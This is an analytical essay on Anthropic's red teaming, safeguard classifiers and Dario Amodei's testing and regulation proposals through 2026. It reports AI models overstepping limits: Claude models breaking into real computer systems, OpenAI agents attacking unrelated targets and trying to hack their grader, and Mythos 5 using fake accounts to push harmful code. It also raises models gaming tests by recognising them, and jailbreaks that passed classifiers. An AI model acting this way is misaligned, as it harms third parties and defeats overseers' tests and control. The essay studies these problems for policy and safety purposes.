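In February 2025 Anthropic opened the improved system to the public for a week. Of 339 participants, four passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The two tests suggest that the classifiers make attacks much more laborious but not impossible.

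Anthropic also began to measure how much a model helps someone plan a biological attack, the comparison missing in 2023. In a trial reported with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, participants wrote plans that graders scored for quality. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had the model without its safeguards averaged 63%. The groups were small, with a margin of about 13 points on each average, and the trial did not test whether participants could build a weapon. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stronger protection, so it released the model with stricter safeguards, including the classifiers.

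The absence of coding attacks from the 2022 red teaming looks more serious now that models operate computers. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. It planned an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models.

### What became of the policy proposals

In 2022, Anthropic asked the research community to agree on how to red team, including who should do it, how to protect the red teamers, what to tell them and what counts as success. It also asked for shared norms on publishing the findings. In the September policy memo, Anthropic added that developers should red team regularly and offered to help create common practices.

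Governments took up the general idea of red teaming within a year. On 21 July 2023, Anthropic and other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House that included "internal and external security testing" for risks such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, but gave little detail on method. The following month, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, attacked language models from several companies in a public exercise. The event brought more people into red teaming, but it did not resolve how to interpret the results. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) quotes critics who drew on the event to argue that red teaming "cannot effectively assess and mitigate" harms in real social settings.

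Formal standards are still in preparation. ISO/IEC, the joint program of two international standards bodies, registered a specification on AI red teaming as a project in April 2025. It is meant to cover terminology, the choice of risks, and how to plan and carry out a test. A working group has drafted another ISO/IEC document, on the quality of text-generating systems, which builds on the specification. In the United States, the *CAISI Research Blog*, from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, presents public competitions as a way to assess the security of AI systems.

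The definition of red teaming remains unsettled. *AI Red Teaming*, published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as third-party evaluation, which would exclude Anthropic's 2022 study because the company tested its own models. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) dated the start of language model red teaming to the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, three months after Anthropic's paper.

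The lack of agreement affects red-teaming results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, such as length, examples and definitions of harm. They then adapted five real sets of instructions, including Anthropic's from 2022, and gave them to an AI attacker. In about 20,800 usable attacks on five models, the attacker succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. It succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined harm and 18.7% when they did not.

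These two comparisons are tentative, because examples and definitions came with particular templates and the team could not separate their effects from other differences between the five templates. The effect of the type of harm named in the instructions is firmer, because the team varied it deliberately. Changing it shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for changing the target model. People may also respond to instructions differently from an AI attacker. Still, an attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the attackers were told to do.

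Publication norms have developed even less, and Anthropic has become more selective about what it publishes. In 2022 it released nearly everything except the preference model. In 2023 it kept the biological findings confidential, briefed governments and other AI companies, and began testing a process for reporting such risks privately. The difference in subject justifies much of this secrecy, but the public now depends more on the company's word. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper, calls on a leading AI conference to set such standards. Feffer and colleagues propose that when a test's exact instructions are too sensitive to publish, developers at least describe the test along the thirteen dimensions, so that readers can judge which results are comparable.

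## How Amodei has used red teaming in policy arguments, 2023–2026

### The Senate testimony of July 2023

Amodei briefly cited the red-teaming paper to a subcommittee of the US Senate eleven months after it came out. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, prepared for a hearing on 25 July, Amodei (2023) listed "early work on red teaming" among Anthropic's research and linked to the paper. He added that red teaming had featured prominently in the commitments AI companies had made at the White House four days earlier.

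He then sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. Bias, misinformation and loss of privacy were short-term risks, and he wrote that Anthropic's red teaming was "designed to reduce a wide range" of these. That is a fair description of the 2022 study, whose crowdworkers mostly sought offensive or unethical answers. Long-term risks came from autonomous systems that people might fail to control. Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on the medium term, two to three years away, when people might misuse AI to cause destruction on a large scale. Here his evidence was Anthropic's six-month study with biosecurity experts, and the 2022 paper played no part. The argument runs as follows:

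1. Making a biological weapon takes some knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks.
2. The models of 2023 could supply part of this knowledge, but incompletely and unreliably.
3. If progress continued at the same pace, models might supply all of it within two to three years, unless developers added safeguards.
4. Many more people could then carry out a large-scale attack. Precautions at careful companies would not be enough, because attackers could build their own model, steal one or adapt one that a developer had released openly.
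5. The law should therefore require developers to test new models during training and before release, and the government should fund research on measurement so that the tests work.

Outsiders could not check the second step, since Amodei described the findings only in outline and offered senators private briefings. The third step depends on a rough calculation. Amodei wrote that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 8,000 times over two to three years. Even a precise figure would measure only what goes into a model, and no one could predict from it when the model could fill a particular gap in a weapons program. Amodei and his co-authors had warned of this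 limit in their 2022 paper *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*.

There is also a gap between the last two steps, because a testing law restrains developers who obey it, while the fourth step is partly about people who would not. Amodei tried to address this gap by also recommending tighter control over chips, chip-making equipment and the storage of trained models. He wanted testing legislation to go further than the White House commitments and require every model to pass set standards before release. He accepted that this might slow AI development substantially, but did not say what the standards should be.

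At the hearing, Amodei acknowledged that existing tests were weak. He said that without a way to measure the risks, all regulation would be "a rubber stamp", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He also expected at least one model to pass its tests and then prove unsafe, so regulators would need the power to recall it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified beside him, put more weight on recall, arguing that a company that could lose its product would have a strong reason to understand how it works.

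Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, compared Anthropic's use of biosecurity experts with another company's reported use of graduate students for the same task. He asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed a high level of expertise but cared more about rules that regulators could revise as they learned which tests worked. He said a test may seem to draw out bad behavior reliably and later prove not to. The judgments of the 2022 crowdworkers would have been a good example of this.

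When asked for his main recommendation, Amodei again chose testing. He did not mind whether a new or existing agency ran it, as long as it happened quickly. For biological risks, he told the senators to aim for 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024".

### How the forecast has held up

Amodei's forecast of two to three years from the hearing points to the period from July 2025 to July 2026. The best support for it came slightly earlier, in Anthropic's May 2025 trial of how much Claude Opus 4 helps people plan a biological attack. Their plans were much better with the model's help, which fits the trend Amodei described but falls some way short of showing that a model can fill in "all the missing pieces".

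In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei still described biological risks as a future danger, writing that they "may soon follow" those in cybersecurity, where the first clear national security risk had appeared. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, which had shown that the most capable models could threaten banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. His 2023 testimony had mentioned cyber misuse as a further possibility, after biology.

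Amodei was right that models would become much more useful to attackers, but he probably expected this somewhat too early in biology. The forecast is hard to refute because it assumed that developers would not add safeguards. Anthropic did add them, so a period without a biological attack would be consistent with either a good forecast or an exaggerated one. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, also updated the company's threshold for models that could help develop novel biological and chemical weapons.

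### Disclosure instead of required tests

By 2025 Amodei was asking lawmakers for less than he had before. Anthropic supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and the tests they run, and to report serious incidents, but did not require them to pass any tests. It helped pass SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and, in early 2026, SB 315 in Illinois, and it argued for a similar federal standard.

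In a June 2025 *New York Times* piece, Amodei also opposed an attempt to stop states from regulating AI when no federal law existed to replace state laws. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his later account of that dispute.

Amodei explained the choice of disclosure a year later. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, Anthropic could see that AI might become dangerous but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written too early might impose pointless work and miss the main risks. He said this had happened with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, where requirements of little importance could take up 95% of the effort. Laws are also slower to rewrite than company policies. He had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks, for the same reasons. In the meantime, disclosure would produce evidence for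 better laws.

There was a political reason too. Most policymakers favored leaving the industry alone, and measures such as disclosure "felt like all that was possible".

This explanation is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the testimony. Amodei already knew in 2023 that the science of testing was immature, and he concluded that Congress should require tests, fund the research and revise the rules along the way. The June essay does not mention this recommendation. If his original deadline was right, waiting for clearer evidence used up most of the time available. He now worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology.

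### The return to mandatory testing in 2026

In the June essay, Amodei returned to required tests and described them in more detail than in 2023. A "qualified third party" would test every model above a set amount of computation for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency, as at the Federal Aviation Administration, or for private organizations that the government licenses and inspects. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but only for these four risks and with protections against political favoritism.

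The essay presents red teaming as a security duty. Companies should protect their models' parameters from theft and carry out "regular red teaming and penetration testing", which means trying to break into their own computer systems. This is close to the term's older meaning in computer security. The 2022 paper used the term for attempts to make the model itself misbehave, which would presumably fall under the third-party tests.

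Anthropic published a fuller proposal alongside the essay. Under it, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep companies from choosing a lenient one.

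In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must also slow down. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and in one incident a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. His first remedy was embedded evaluators, outsiders with lasting, employee-like access to a company. They would check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

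Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies. On 15 October it announced that it was giving six people from METR nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). The company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

Part 2 followed on 30 November and set out five principles for federal legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

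- **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) or to use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed organizations test these models, and the government can block internal training and use as well as commercial release.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company admits them.
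- **A speed limit.** A waiting period, for example, would keep a much more capable model from immediately helping to build its successors.
- **Pacing.** The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block has grown since June, when Amodei applied it to a model's deployment. A company can run a dangerous model internally for months before any customer sees it, so a test just before release may come too late. Amodei recommended testing models at checkpoints during training as early as 2023.

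Anthropic has adopted a milder version of the speed limit. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

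Amodei no longer uses the 2022 paper in this argument. The June essay does not name it. In September, he links to the 2023 testimony as an example of Anthropic's support for regulation, and in the opening of Part 2, he links to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* when he looks back on his early work on AI risk. The omission makes sense because the case for mandatory testing now depends on dangerous capabilities and on agents that act by themselves, which the 2022 paper did not study.

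### Who should write the rules

Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to its own advantage. Senator Josh Hawley raised a related concern in 2023, when he questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic and warned against letting a few companies control AI.

To answer the charge that his rules would shut out smaller rivals, Amodei would apply them only above a threshold. His proposal bases the threshold on computation, while other bills set it at $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them compliance burdens. The cost of an evaluator would also weigh more on a developer just above the threshold than on Anthropic. Under the pacing rules, a waiting period for the leading models might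 help competitors catch up, but a limit on the whole industry might keep the current leaders ahead. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November essay, although one morning's price is weak evidence.

Some of the proposals run against the company's interests. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes letting companies escape liability for harm by showing that they followed the rules. His position on liability addresses a concern raised by Blumenthal, who said at the 2023 hearing that industries often capture their regulators and that the right to sue is a good check on this.

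Another objection is that the head of an AI company should not set the terms at all. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the country needs AI expertise "that is not owned by AI companies". Amodei partly agrees. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single careless company can endanger the public however well the others behave. That is a good argument for binding rules, but the question of who should draft them remains. The better protection is for legislators to hear from people with no stake in the outcome, as the Senate did in 2023 when it invited Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, to testify alongside Amodei.

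Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supports the proposals on state law and liability but rejects the strategy behind them. Amodei hopes that other companies will follow Anthropic's example and adopt safer practices, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example also speeds up their race toward superintelligence, and that its own standards are still "woefully inadequate". He adds that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that good choices can make the risks very small. Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up the field but says that Anthropic's record justifies the approach overall. The case for the testing proposals does not depend on who is right, since Mowshowitz's pessimism is if anything a reason for stricter tests.

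Others fear that such rules would let China catch up. Since 2023, Amodei has given much the same answer, which is to restrict China's access to advanced chips and use the resulting lead to regulate carefully at home. In the November essay, he also calls for blocking China's remote access to data centers and cracking down on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model.

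### Whether outside testers can do the job

Russell told the Senate in 2023 that no government agency could match the money going into AI, which he put at about ten times the National Science Foundation's budget. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar problem with a proposal to require CAISI, the federal AI testing center, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline, so the rule's effectiveness would depend on the center's staffing. The institute also suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

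Amodei's plan removes one of these weaknesses by giving the government the power to block models, but it still needs enough skilled testers. Slower development would help, and he presents it partly as a way to give third-party evaluators time to confirm that a model is safe.

More time does not help if a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August risk report and concedes there that such awareness may be more common than it believes. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs of a test by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the company's Mythos 5 model took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how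 the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or awareness of the test. If it was awareness, models would pass a mandatory test while being less safe than they look.

Embedded evaluators are a partial remedy because they can examine training and internal use, where a model may encounter fewer signs that it is being tested. Outside scrutiny has already helped in an unplanned way. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases of its models breaking into real systems. Later, while gathering material for METR, its staff found a fourth break-in in transcripts that their search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other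 case as serious.

METR's reviews are more direct evidence of what outsiders add. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the part of Anthropic's August report that deals with misaligned models. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version, without the access embedded evaluators have. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

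The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. They made minor changes in response to comments from Anthropic, but none to their conclusions. Such a review can test a company's reasoning, but it has little chance of finding evidence the company left out of its report.

In November METR published two more studies, this time with much wider access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish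 its main conclusions and say that Anthropic had redacted material. Embedded evaluators can therefore tell the public when they disagree with a company, but the public may be unable to check their reasons.
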